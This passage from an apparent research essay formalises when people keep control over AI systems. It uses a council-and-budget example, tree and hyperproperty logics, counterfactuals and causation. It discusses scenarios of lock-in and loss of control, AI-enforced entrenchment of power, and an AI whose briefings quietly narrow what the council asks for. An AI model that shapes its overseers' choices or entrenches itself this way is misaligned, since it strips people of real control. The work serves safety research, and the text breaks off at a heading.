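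Being unable to reverse a delegation is different from being very unlikely to reverse it. Suppose a council is free to take back its budget every year, but the chance that it does so in any given year is one in a million. It always has a way out, yet there is about a 99.99% chance that it will keep delegating throughout the next century. This council is locked in if lock-in means very probable persistence, but not if it means having no way out.

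### A feedback loop that entrenches beliefs

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) presents a mathematical model of one way lock-in could happen. A group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity, μ. In each round, every person takes a new, noisy measurement and combines her evidence with the AI's latest estimate. The AI forms its estimate by pooling everyone's beliefs. Each person treats that estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains her own earlier belief, so she counts that belief twice. The AI then includes the double-counted belief in its next estimate, which it passes back to everyone.

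Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. The result depends on a single product:

- If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1, everyone's beliefs converge to μ with probability 1.
- If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1, the probability that they converge to μ is 0.

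With 100 people, it is enough for both kinds of trust to exceed 0.1. Above the threshold, the recycled confidence multiplies from round to round, while new measurements add only a fixed amount, so new evidence counts for less and less. (The printed theorem refers to people's private averages, which always converge to μ, but the text and simulations concern the beliefs that people form after hearing from the AI.)

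The theorem rules out convergence to exactly μ, but it sets no minimum on how wrong the group will be. Although Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, the lock-in in their model is the "won't" kind. Measurement errors in the model can be any size, so a very unlikely run of measurements could always bring the group back close to the truth.

They also ran simulations in which a small language model played both 100 people and the authority those people consulted. The people started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as population decline. In each round the authority read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary, and the people then updated their opinions. On all four topics the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the simulated people were told how far to trust the authority and received no new outside evidence, so the simulations can't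 show whether such evidence would have changed the consensus.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. Their main measure was the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. This diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, although other measures of diversity gave more mixed results. They call this early-stage evidence and note that a loss of diversity is weaker than lock-in. Users' concepts might become less varied for a while and then recover.

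### A formula for keeping a way back

To specify the "can't" kind of lock-in, one needs a language for what remains possible. *Computation tree logic* treats the future as a tree that branches wherever more than one thing can happen next. It combines two pairs of symbols. A means "on every trace from here" and E means "on at least one trace from here", while G means "always" and F means "eventually", like □ and ◇ in linear temporal logic. The formula for a permanent way back is:

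AG EF p

In words, from every reachable state, some continuation leads to a state where p is true. This is a *possibility property*, because it concerns what can happen from a state, whether or not it ever does. Equivalently, the world can never enter a state from which p is impossible.

In the council model, let p be mode = self, meaning that the council sets the budget itself. The liveness formula □◇(mode = self) requires the council to keep returning to setting the budget itself, while AG EF p requires only that it always be able to return. Proving □◇(mode = self) also proves AG EF p, since whatever always happens must be possible. But the liveness formula is stronger than many people want, just as a tenant may want the right to leave her flat without a rule that forces her to move every few years.

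### Finding the locked states

A verifier can work backwards to find every state from which p is reachable. She starts a list with the states in which p is already true, adds any state that can lead to a listed state in one step, and repeats until there are no more states to add.

| Round | States that join the list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The six self-run states: c = 1, 2 or 3, with either instruction | 6 |
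| 1 | The four delegated states at c = 3 and c = 2 | 10 |
| 2 | None | 10 |

The other four of the 14 states are locked. Two are the states at c = 0, and two are the delegated states at c = 1. In the latter two, the council still knows how to write a budget, and an auditor who checks that c ≥ 1 will find nothing wrong. But because the council has delegated, its competence will be 0 next year, and after that it can never do the work again. Its last chance to avoid lock-in therefore comes a year before its competence reaches 0.

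Forethought's essay describes a political version of this gap. Rulers who can hold power for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return might then come well before anyone has the technology to hold power indefinitely.

Lock-in can be a property of states. In the council model, p is reachable exactly when "c ≥ 2 or mode = self" holds, so AG EF p holds if and only if that predicate is an invariant. The council can violate this predicate, since three delegated years in a row lead to a locked state. Under the one-year bylaw, competence never falls below 2, so AG EF p holds. In any finite model, a defender of state predicates can likewise compute the set of states from which p is reachable once, then treat it as a safe region.

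However, the list comes from the transitions, and nobody could work it out from what the variables mean. Suppose a college offers the council an evening course. In any year that begins with c = 0, the council may take the course while the AI writes the budget. If it does, the next year begins with c = 1. The variables and the 14 reachable states stay the same, but there are now 56 transitions instead of 48, because each of the two states at c = 0 can also lead to the four states at c = 1. Every state now has a way back, so AG EF p holds.

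The councils with and without the course have the same reachable states, but only one of them can become locked in. The pair therefore counts against state predicates. A defender of state predicates can add a variable for whether the course is available, but she then has to know that the course matters and notice if the college closes.

### Why this is not a trace property

Nobody has to enrol, so every trace of the council without the course is also a trace of the council with the course available. Closing the college therefore only removes the traces in which the council takes the course.

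Deleting traces cannot break a trace property, because the remaining traces all satisfied it already. Closing the college only deletes traces, but it breaks AG EF p because it removes the only way back from c = 0. Therefore, no trace property is equivalent to AG EF p.

Engineers often make a system safer by restricting what it can do. A restriction can't violate an invariant or any other trace property that already held, but it can violate a possibility property. For example, a security rule that stops anyone from changing an AI's settings also stops its operators from correcting it. Similarly, a simplified model that over-approximates a system may contain a path back to p that the real system lacks, so a proof of AG EF p in the model may not carry over.

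### Commitments that the records miss

A trace can also fail to show when people lose an option. Suppose two councils each delegate the budget for one pilot year, and the public record shows only who set the budget each year.

- The *late-deciding council* runs the pilot first. It then chooses either to set every later budget itself or to delegate forever.
- The *early-deciding council* makes the same choice in private before the pilot, and signs a contract that it can't break.

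Each council has the same two possible records. Either the AI sets the first budget and the council sets the rest, or the AI sets them all. But during the pilot year, both records are still possible for the late-deciding council, while the early-deciding council may already have permanently given up control of its budget. Because the two sets of possible records are identical, no condition on the records can distinguish the councils, even one that compares all the possible records with one another.

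AG EF p can differ between systems with the same records. Suppose one council may delegate or do the work in any year, with no loss of skill. A second council has the same freedom, except that in any year it may secretly sign a contract to delegate forever. The contract adds no new records, because the first council might also happen to delegate forever. But once the second council has signed, it can no longer take its budget back, as the first always can.

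The obvious remedy is to record more. If the world model has a variable for the contract, the pilot year is a different state depending on whether the council has signed, and working backwards gives the right answer in both cases. The problem arises only when the records leave some variables out, as they usually do. For instance, if the commitment lies in the AI's training, its behaviour during the pilot may reveal nothing about whether it would hand the work back.

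### Rewarding a system for keeping options open

The distinction between what happens and what could happen also matters for training. In *reinforcement learning*, a designer describes a task with a *reward function*, which assigns a reward to each action in each state. The AI is trained to find a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Rewards are usually *scalar*, meaning a single number, and *Markovian*, meaning they depend only on the current step.

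Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". They call tasks of this kind *modal* because they concern what is possible. Markovian rewards can't express such tasks, and Skalse and Abate point out that linear temporal logic can't either, since its formulas describe only what actually occurs.

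They define a *modal reward function* as one that may depend on the transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state, as well as on the state s and the action a:

R◇(s, a, τ)

For example, an AI might lose a point whenever it enters a state from which it can't return to the start. Whether it can return depends on τ. Their theorem has two parts:

1. For any modal reward function and any *one* transition function, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies in the same order.
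2. No single ordinary reward function does this for *every* transition function, unless the modal reward function is vacuous.

"Vacuous" means that some ordinary reward function already gives the same ranking under every τ, so part 2 follows directly from the definition. Part 1 follows because the modal reward depends only on s and a once τ is fixed. The theorem also counts a task as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies correctly, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate chose this demanding standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. If only the best policy mattered, an ordinary reward could pick out any policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

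In the council example, a designer can penalise the four locked states when there is no evening course. If the college then opens the course, the same reward function penalises states that now have a way back.

Skalse and Abate think that part 1 offers little help, because the designer would have to list every state with a way back. Much of the point of reinforcement learning is that the AI can pursue a task in an environment nobody has mapped. Their objection is weaker for guaranteed-safe AI, where the verifier already has a world model and can compute the list. But the list will be wrong if the model is wrong, and someone has to recompute it whenever the rules change.

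They also sketch a method, which they did not implement, for training an AI on modal tasks directly. While learning its main task, the AI would also learn how well it could return to the start from each state. Its reward for the main task would then fall to zero in any state from which it couldn't return. As written, this works only if the main rewards are never negative, because otherwise entering a state with no way back could cancel a penalty.

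*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. These include ordinary rewards, linear temporal logic, and *reward machines*, which add a small memory to the reward, much as a monitor automaton adds one to a system. Several can each express tasks that the others can't, and Subramani and colleagues argue that none of the 17 is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques.

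Their comparison lets the designer choose a new objective for each environment, so it doesn't settle which of these can express the requirement that a way back always exists. With that freedom, ordinary rewards can express every modal task, as part 1 of Skalse and Abate's theorem shows. The difficulty appears only when one specification has to work in many environments, or in an environment whose rules may change.

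### Possible for whom?

AG EF p may also be too easy to satisfy. It requires some sequence of events to lead to p, no matter who has to act. In the original council model, only the council makes choices, so it can bring about whatever is possible. Now suppose the company selling the AI decides whether the council may take the evening course. AG EF p still holds because the company might agree, but the company might also refuse every year, and the council could do nothing about it.

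A stronger condition requires that the council have a strategy that leads to p whatever everyone else does. *Alternating-time temporal logic* can express this, and a verifier can check it with a small change to the backward computation. The verifier adds a state where the council chooses if at least one option leads to a listed state, but adds a state where the company chooses only if *all* options do. When the company controls admission to the course, the list stops at 10 states and the same four are locked, even though AG EF p holds.

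This answers much of MacAskill's objection to "cannot escape". If a dictator could step down but won't, a return to self-government is possible, but the citizens can't bring it about. The society is locked in *for them*, in the strict sense of "can't", but not for the dictator. This reply doesn't cover all of MacAskill's cases, however. He expects that the subjects of a dictatorship built with AGI would probably support it, because someone would have designed them to. They might have the power to change their government and never want to use it. To count this as lock-in, a specification would need to include either the probability that they act or a condition on how they came to have their preferences.

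Even a winning strategy may be of little use in practice. Only one of a safe's million possible combinations opens it, and someone who doesn't know which can't reliably open it today. People also have to act together. Gruetzemacher counts as an accidental loss of control a case in which people depend on AI systems for so long that they can't collectively decide to shut them off. A formula about what "the citizens" can do as a group assumes that they can coordinate, which they can't in this case. AG EF p also doesn't distinguish a way back that requires shutting down the electricity grid from one that takes a phone call.

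### When people want lock-in

Some lock-in is deliberate. A constitutional right, for example, is meant to be hard for later governments to remove. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AGI to make a constitution last indefinitely. It would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, give it control of the police and military robots, and store copies of it in several places. It could also reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still interpret the constitution the same way. Someone who fears a future fascist takeover could think it reckless *not* to do something like this.

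One reply is that AG EF p forbids only lock-in that makes p unreachable. A specification can leave out options that people want to close, such as a government's ability to bring back slavery.

A specification also can't protect every option, because some choices permanently remove other options. The one-year bylaw, for example, keeps AG EF p true by preventing the council from delegating two years in a row. If the council can repeal the bylaw by an ordinary vote, the traces that lead to c = 0 return, and AG EF p fails. If nobody can ever repeal it, the bylaw itself is locked in.

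Whoever writes the specification must therefore decide which options to protect. One candidate is the ability to amend the rules, so that p is "the citizens can change the constitution". MacAskill allows for something similar when he discusses values that contain a recipe for how they might change. Another approach is to give every commitment an end date. MacAskill mentions treaties that AGI would enforce but that need not last forever. AG EF p sets no deadline, so it is compatible with a treaty that expires after twenty years but also with one that expires after a thousand. A specification meant to protect people now alive would have to add a deadline, for instance by requiring that p be reachable within ten years from every reachable state.

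## Counterfactual dependence and properties of sets of traces

Suppose a council's competence has fallen to 0, so it has to delegate from now on, and it asks for budget A every year. The Follower AI obeys the council, while the Fixed AI always adopts A. With either AI, the state (0, delegate, A, A) repeats forever, so the trace is the same. But if the council had asked for B, only the Follower would have adopted it.

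A longer record wouldn't reveal the difference, because the two cases have identical histories and futures. They differ in a run that never happens, in which the council asks for B. With the Follower, the budget has *counterfactual dependence* on the council's instruction, meaning that it would have been different if the council had chosen differently, all else being equal. A world model contains the runs that never happen, so a verifier can examine them, but she needs a specification that compares traces with one another.

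### Conditions on a whole set of traces

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, worked out a general theory of such specifications. A *hyperproperty* is a set of allowed trace sets. If T is the set of all of a system's traces, then:

- The system satisfies a trace property P if T ⊆ P, meaning that each trace, taken alone, is in P.
- The system satisfies a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H, meaning that T as a whole is one of the allowed sets.

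"The system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property. "The average response time over all runs is at most one second" is not, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are. Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P.

Some hyperproperties are nearly as convenient to verify as invariants. A hyperproperty is *k-safety* if any violation by a system can be proved from at most k finite beginnings of its traces, whatever else the system does. Ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1. For k = 2, a verifier can use *self-composition*, running two copies of the system side by side. A comparison of two traces then becomes a condition on one trace of the combined system, and the verifier can look for an inductive invariant over pairs of states.

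*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced *HyperLTL*, which is linear temporal logic with names for traces. A formula begins with quantifiers, where ∀π means "for every trace π" and ∃π means "for some trace π". A subscript shows which trace a variable belongs to, so o_π is the budget on trace π. The operators G and F move along all the named traces in step. For example, G(o_π ↔ o_π′) means that π and π′ have the same budget as each other in every year.

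### From keeping secrets to keeping control

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a security requirement called *noninterference*, which defines exactly what it means for one party to make no difference to another. SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, summarises it as the condition that nothing one party does can influence what the other later sees. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner 2025) describes the comparison behind it. On a military computer, for example, a clerk without clearance must see exactly the same screen in every run as they would if everything the general did were removed from that run. If the screen would change, the clerk may be able to work out something about the general's secret orders.

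Goguen and Meseguer's approach also resembles guaranteed-safe AI in structure. According to *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, they kept the model of a system separate from the policy it should satisfy, and verification checks the model against the policy.

For control, the aim is the reverse. The clerk's screen must not depend on the general's secret input, but the city's budget *must* depend on the council's instruction. The same mathematics serves both purposes. Let e stand for everything other than the council's instructions and what follows from them. The council has no influence if:

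∀π ∀π′. G(e_π ↔ e_π′) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

In words, any two traces that agree on e in every year also agree on the budget in every year. The formula omits the instruction u because it is the only thing left that could differ between the two traces. Security researchers use a formula of this form for *observational determinism*, with public inputs in place of e and public outputs in place of o.

The council has influence from every trace if:

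∀π ∃π′. G(e_π ↔ e_π′) ∧ F(o_π ≠ o_π′)

In words, for every trace there is another that agrees with it on e in every year but has a different budget in at least one. This is stronger than the negation of the first formula, which requires only one such pair of traces.

For example, suppose that the city's tax revenue, r, is either high or low each year, independently of the council's instructions. At c = 0, competence and mode never change, so r is the only part of e that varies.

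| AI | How it picks the budget | No influence | Influence from every trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | As the council asks | False | True |
| Slow Follower | As the council asked last year (A in the first year) | False | True |
| Fixed | Always A | True | False |
| Revenue | A after a high-revenue year, B after a low one (A in the first year) | True | False |
| Fair-weather | As the council asks when revenue is high, A when it is low | False | False |

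The two formulas differ on the Fair-weather AI. The council influences budgets in good years but loses its say when money is short. If revenue is low forever, no change to the council's instructions would alter any budget. A specification that rules out only "no influence" would still accept this AI.

Comparing the Slow Follower with the Revenue AI tests state predicates in a way the matched pair could not. From the second year onwards, all eight combinations of instruction, revenue and budget can occur with either AI, so the two systems have the same reachable states and therefore the same invariants. Yet the council decides next year's budget with the Slow Follower and has no say in it with the Revenue AI.

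"No influence" is not quite a 2-safety hyperproperty as written. Two finite records with the same revenue and different budgets don't refute it, because revenue might differ later and the formula applies only to traces that agree on revenue forever. Requiring the budgets to agree for as long as everything else has agreed fixes this, because two finite records can refute the new version. The two versions are equivalent when revenue can take either value in any year, whatever has happened before.

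"Influence from every trace" can't be repaired this way, because however many records an auditor collects, the trace that would show the council's influence might be one she hasn't seen.

Security researchers use formulas with the same structure as the second one for a different purpose. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, give one for *opacity*, which means that an observer cannot work out whether some fact is true. For every run, there must be another that looks the same to her but in which the fact is different. If she can see everything in e, influence from every trace means she can never deduce the complete list of budgets without knowing what the council asked for. The budgets are therefore not a foregone conclusion, which is half of how Chin and colleagues define control.

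### All else being equal

The formulas give correct results only if e is chosen well. Suppose an AI tosses a coin each year to choose the budget. If e leaves out the coin toss, every trace has an alternative with the same revenue and a different budget, so the formula wrongly implies that the council has influence. Goguen and Meseguer avoided this problem by considering only deterministic machines, as Clarkson and Schneider point out. In a model with chance events, the modeller can include the coin toss in e.

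She can also put too much in e. Suppose the AI first writes the council's instruction into a memo and then draws up the budget from the memo. Traces that agree on the memo agree on the budget, so if e includes the memo, the council appears to have no influence. The modeller therefore has to know which variables depend on the instruction before she can write the formula. The security researcher John McLean met a related difficulty. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, he calls the proper treatment of causal factors "very tricky" and concludes that it requires treating programs themselves as inputs to a system. The council example requires this too, because whoever replaces the Follower with the Fixed AI changes later budgets without giving any instruction.

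Computation tree logic, the language of AG EF, also has quantifiers over traces, but it can refer to only one trace at a time, so it can't compare traces with one another. The same is true of CTL\*, a more flexible version that combines A and E freely with the temporal operators. For example, neither can express "on every trace, there is another trace with the same revenue and a different budget". As Clarkson and colleagues explain, when the second quantifier introduces a new trace, the first trace leaves scope. The rest of the formula describes only the new trace, so it can't compare the two traces' revenues.

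The verifier can avoid this problem if only the next year matters. It can list the possible values of e and check, in each reachable state, that budgets A and B are both still possible whether next year's revenue is high or low. CTL can express this check, and any system that passes it also has influence from every trace, provided that e includes all the coin tosses. But the Slow Follower fails it, because this year's instruction has already settled next year's budget. To cover influence that takes longer to act, the verifier would need to compare whole sequences of revenue, of which there are infinitely many. Koleini and colleagues note that even the modal μ-calculus, which is more expressive than CTL\*, can't express every opacity policy.

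### Why no trace property is enough

The Slow Follower and the Revenue AI have different traces, so a trace property can distinguish them. For example, only the Slow Follower always adopts what the council asked for the year before. But no trace property is equivalent to influence from every trace. Suppose some trace property P were.

1. Let T be the set of traces with the Follower at c = 0. The council has influence from every one of them, so T ⊆ P.
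2. Let S contain a single trace from T, in which revenue is always high and the council always asks for A and gets it. Since S ⊆ T, it follows that S ⊆ P.
3. A system whose only trace is the one in S therefore satisfies P. But it has no second trace, so nothing could have gone differently and the council has no influence. This contradicts the assumption that P is equivalent to influence.

The same argument rules out any invariant, since every invariant has an equivalent trace property. It also means engineers can destroy influence by restricting a system, just as they can destroy a way back. Restricting a system preserves "no influence", because removing traces can't create a new pair that disagrees.

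Removing some of a program's possible runs can break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer narrows the choices so that the program always outputs the secret bit, every remaining run was already allowed, but the output now reveals the secret.

The obvious substitute for influence is the trace property "always o = u", meaning that the AI always does as the council asks. The single-trace system in the proof satisfies it. Such a system could plausibly arise, since the council whose AI-written briefings never mention budget B may only ever ask for A. Its AI would pass any test of obedience, even though the council's instructions are settled in advance.

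A Contrary AI, which always adopts the budget that the council did *not* ask for, fails in the opposite way, since it gives the council influence from every trace but never does as it is told. Obedience and influence are therefore separate requirements, and a specification can include both. If o = u always holds, influence from every trace means that for each trace there is another with the same e and a different instruction, so e must not determine what the council requests.

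Whether verification detects the problem with the briefings depends on how the model represents the council. A cautious modeller who lists everything people might do, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, may keep "ask for B" on the list. The model then still has traces in which the council asks for B and gets it, so the formula holds. To detect the capture, the modeller would have to remove requests that the council is no longer in a position to make.

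Some would say she shouldn't remove those traces, because the members could still say "B" and the AI would still obey. On this view, the council remains in control and merely prefers not to say it. But the AI's own briefings produced that preference, and a member who has never heard of B can hardly choose to ask for it. HyperLTL can't settle this dispute, because both sides accept the formula and disagree about which traces belong in the model.

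### Influence that runs out or can't be used

The formula for influence is satisfied if an alternative trace has a different budget in just one year. Suppose the original council, which starts at c = 3, has the Fixed AI, and the city's charter requires the council to run the first budget itself. If e includes the council's decisions about delegation, every trace has an alternative in which the first instruction and the first budget are different. So the formula holds, even though on some traces the council delegates from the second year onwards and its instructions never affect the budget again.

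Clarkson and colleagues also define HyperCTL\*, which allows a quantifier to come after a temporal operator. The quantifier then ranges over the runs that continue from the current state. In this language, influence that never runs out is:

∀π. G ∃π′. (G(e_π ↔ e_π′) ∧ F(o_π ≠ o_π′))

The council with the Fixed AI now fails, because once permanent delegation begins, no later instruction changes a budget. To allow for the possibility that the council takes the work back, at least for a while, the modeller can also treat the council's decisions about delegation as human input and remove them from e, along with the competence that depends on them. With the Fixed AI, influence then fails in exactly the four locked states, from which the council can never set the budget itself again. With the Follower, influence never fails, even at c = 0. AG EF (mode = self) has the same truth value for both AIs,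 so it doesn't distinguish a council that has lost only its skills from one that has also lost its influence over the budget.

Even lasting influence may be useless to the people who have it. Suppose the council must instruct an AI before knowing the year's revenue, and the AI does what the council asks if revenue is high and the opposite if revenue is low. Changing the instruction always changes the budget, so the formula holds. But the council can't reliably get the budget it wants, and reliability is the other part of what Chin and colleagues mean by control.

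Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, combine temporal operators with operators for counterfactuals and knowledge to specify who must know what would have made a difference. In their example, a job applicant gets an offer only if her details match what a recruiter secretly prefers that round. They compare a version in which she sees the recruiter's preferences afterwards, and so knows what would have won her the offer, with one in which she never finds out. Finkbeiner and Siber point out that she can bring about the same outcomes in both versions, because the explanation arrives after she has applied. Similarly, learning last year's revenue would explain last year's surprise to the council but wouldn't help it choose this year's instruction.

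### Lewis's counterfactuals on traces

On David Lewis's account, the best known, "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true, roughly, if Y happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which X happens. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) applies this to traces. Trace A is at least as close to the actual trace as trace B is if every change A makes to the actual trace is also in B. The paper's example is a lift that shuttles between the bottom and middle floors of a three-storey building. If it had ever gone up twice in a row, it *would* have reached the top floor, because it does so wherever the change is made. It *might* have been there two steps after the start, because one way of making the change puts it there.

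If the council had asked for B in year 5, the city would have had budget B that year with the Follower, but not with the Fixed AI. This counterfactual dependence is more specific than influence from every trace, where the alternative may change any number of instructions. Suppose an AI adopts B only once the council has asked for it three years in a row. A council that always asks for A has influence, because it could have asked for B every year. But no budget depends on any *one* of its requests, because changing only that request would leave every budget the same.

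Lewis's account is harder to apply to infinite traces, because there may be no closest trace in which X happens. Suppose the council asks for A forever, and we ask what would have happened if it had eventually switched to B for good. The later the switch, the closer the trace is to the actual one, so no trace is closest. Lewis foresaw such cases, and his exact definition doesn't require a closest world. It counts "if X had happened, Y would have happened" as true if X happens in some world and if Y happens in every X-world at least as close as that one. The statement also counts as true if X is impossible.

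The other complication is that some changes aren't comparable. A trace that changes only the instruction in year 1 is neither closer to the actual trace nor further from it than one that changes only the instruction in year 2. Suppose an AI obeys in odd-numbered years and adopts A in even ones, and the council has always asked for A. "If the council had asked for B in some year, it would have got B" should be false, because a request in year 2 would have failed. Lewis's definition makes it true, because the trace that changes only year 1 is enough to satisfy it. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore add two operators that give the intended meanings of "would" and "might" when there are several incomparable ways to make a change.

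### Preemption

Counterfactual dependence is not the same as causation. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) recounts a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Suzy caused the bottle to break, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it instead. Philosophers call this *preemption*, because one cause acts before another that would have produced the same effect.

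A Backup AI can do the same to the council. Over a two-year period it does as the council asks, except that if the city didn't get budget A in the first year, the AI adopts A in the second, whatever the instruction. Suppose the council asks for A and then B, and gets them in that order. Did its first request cause the city to have budget A at least once? If it had asked for B in the first year, the city would have had B and then A. All four possible pairs of instructions lead to A at least once, so the council has no influence over whether that happens.

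Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation* to deal with such cases. In the version that Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*, use, some variables having the values they do is a cause of an effect if:

1. They really have those values, and the effect really occurs.
2. There is some set of other variables such that, if we keep these at the values they actually had and change the supposed cause, the effect doesn't occur.
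3. No smaller part of the supposed cause satisfies the first two conditions.

The variables that stay at their actual values in the second condition are called a *contingency*. In the council's case, the second budget stays at its actual value, B, while the first request is changed to B. The city then has B in both years and never gets A. The first request is therefore an actual cause of A, as most people would say. This example has the same structure as one by Coenen and colleagues with secret inputs and public outputs.

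The Backup AI could never produce two years of B, so the test considers something outside the system's own traces. Coenen and colleagues recognise this, and their definition modifies the system when it applies a contingency. HyperLTL formulas for influence never leave the system's traces. This is why the two approaches disagree about the Backup AI: the council caused the outcome but could not have prevented it. For deciding who is to blame for a bad budget, the causal answer seems the relevant one. Someone who wants to know whether the council is in control has more reason to care that every instruction led to the same result. (Frankfurt cases, in the philosophy of free will, use similar backups to question whether alternatives matter.)

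### Causes as events and as temporal properties

Halpern and Pearl's definition applies to a fixed list of variables, while an AI system may go on interacting with people indefinitely. Dimitrova and Majumdar (2019), in *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems (Extended Abstract)*, extended the approach to components that interact repeatedly over time, with debugging and liability among their aims. Coenen and colleagues extended it to violations of hyperproperties. When a system violates a HyperLTL formula that begins with "for all traces", a verification tool can return traces that show the violation, but it may be hard to see what went wrong. Their method looks for a smallest set of input events, each at a particular time on a particular trace, that caused the violation.

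A violation of "no influence" would be good news for the council. The tool would return two traces with the same revenue and different budgets, and the method would then identify the instructions that made the difference. The method helps much less when "influence from every trace" fails. The tool can return a trace on which the council had no influence, but the reason is that no suitable alternative trace exists, which is a fact about the whole system. Coenen and colleagues leave out such explanations for this reason.

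A list of events is also an awkward way to describe some causes, because it may be infinite and doesn't show whether the events mattered individually or only together. Later work therefore treats causes as temporal properties. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple characterisation of them. The cause is the largest set of traces such that the effect occurs in every trace in the set and, for each trace it includes, the set also includes every trace at least as close to the actual one.

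Suppose the council asks for A every year and gets it. With the Follower, the cause of "A every year" is "the council asks for A every year". With the Fixed AI, the effect occurs on every trace, so the largest set contains all the traces and the cause is a trivial property that every trace has. The cause of "A at least once" is trivial in the same way with the Backup AI. This definition doesn't use contingencies, so it agrees with influence about preemption and disagrees with Halpern and Pearl.

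Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, state the definition so that it also handles chance. The effect must occur on every trace with the same inputs as the actual one. If an AI tossed a coin and happened to adopt A, the council's request for A is therefore not its cause, because the same request could have been followed by B. Carelli and colleagues also asked what kind of cause each kind of effect has:

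- If the effect is a safety property, such as "A every year", so is its cause.
- If the effect is a recurrence property, such as "A again and again, forever", so is its cause.
- If the effect is a persistence property, such as "from some year on, always A", its cause may be of a different kind.

The last result matters for lock-in because "from some year on, always" is a natural way to describe lock-in. An analyst looking for the cause of such an outcome can't assume that the cause has the same form. The description of a cause can also be enormous. Carelli and colleagues found families of cases in which it grows exponentially with the size of the system and doubly exponentially with the size of the effect's description.

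Frenkel and Rutman Moshe study *sufficient reasons*, which are easier to relate to control. A sufficient reason for an outcome is a set of input events from the actual trace that would guarantee the outcome however the other inputs changed. In the bottle example, Suzy's throw and Billy's throw are each a minimal sufficient reason, regardless of whose rock arrived first. Checking whether a set of events is a sufficient reason is in the same complexity class as checking an ordinary formula of linear temporal logic.

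In these terms, the council has influence over an outcome on a given trace exactly when everything in e together is *not* a sufficient reason for that outcome. With the Fixed AI, even the empty set of events is a sufficient reason for budget A.

Sufficient reasons can also show when an option closed. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe describe a system that shares a resource between two users but never again serves the second once the first has made a request. If both users make requests at every step of a run, the first user's opening request is a sufficient reason for the second never to get access, whatever either user requests later.

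## Whether control requires that things could have gone otherwise

The case for comparing traces depends on the premise that people control an outcome only if it could have been different. Chin and colleagues include this premise in their definition of control by excluding foregone conclusions. If the premise is false, a council might control its budget even on a trace where the formulas for influence do not hold.

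Philosophers have debated a premise closely related to this one, the *principle of alternate possibilities*, which holds that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. The principle fits everyday excuses such as "I had no choice", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) it has had broad support. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that the principle is false.

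### Frankfurt's intervener

Suppose Jones has decided, for his own reasons, to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear alone, he isn't responsible for the act. If he instead acts on his original decision, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though the threat would have been enough to make him do it.

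An opponent could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt's main example removes that option. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to choose something else, Black will make him choose the action, by hypnosis or by interfering directly with his brain if necessary. But Jones chooses the action on his own, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but it seems wrong to excuse him, because Black had no effect on what he did. Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place.

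The test in this example is whether the person would still have done the same thing for the same reasons without whatever made the alternatives impossible. Jones would have, so his lack of alternatives doesn't help explain his action. Frankfurt therefore proposes the narrower principle that a person is not responsible for an action if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

Some philosophers think the original principle survives. The lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describe a common reply, the "flicker of freedom". Black needs an early sign of what Jones is about to decide, such as a moment of hesitation. Whether Jones gives that sign is up to him, so he still has a small alternative. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* claims that Frankfurt's stories should not change the mind of anyone who already believes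 the principle.

Someone who cares about control rather than blame doesn't need to settle this dispute. Frankfurt grants that what Jones does "is not up to him", since Jones will perform the same action with or without Black's help. A small alternative at the start, such as a hesitation, doesn't change that. John Martin Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) accepts that responsibility need not require control. On this reading, Jones is responsible for something he doesn't control, so Frankfurt's case doesn't threaten the premise about control.

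### Two kinds of control

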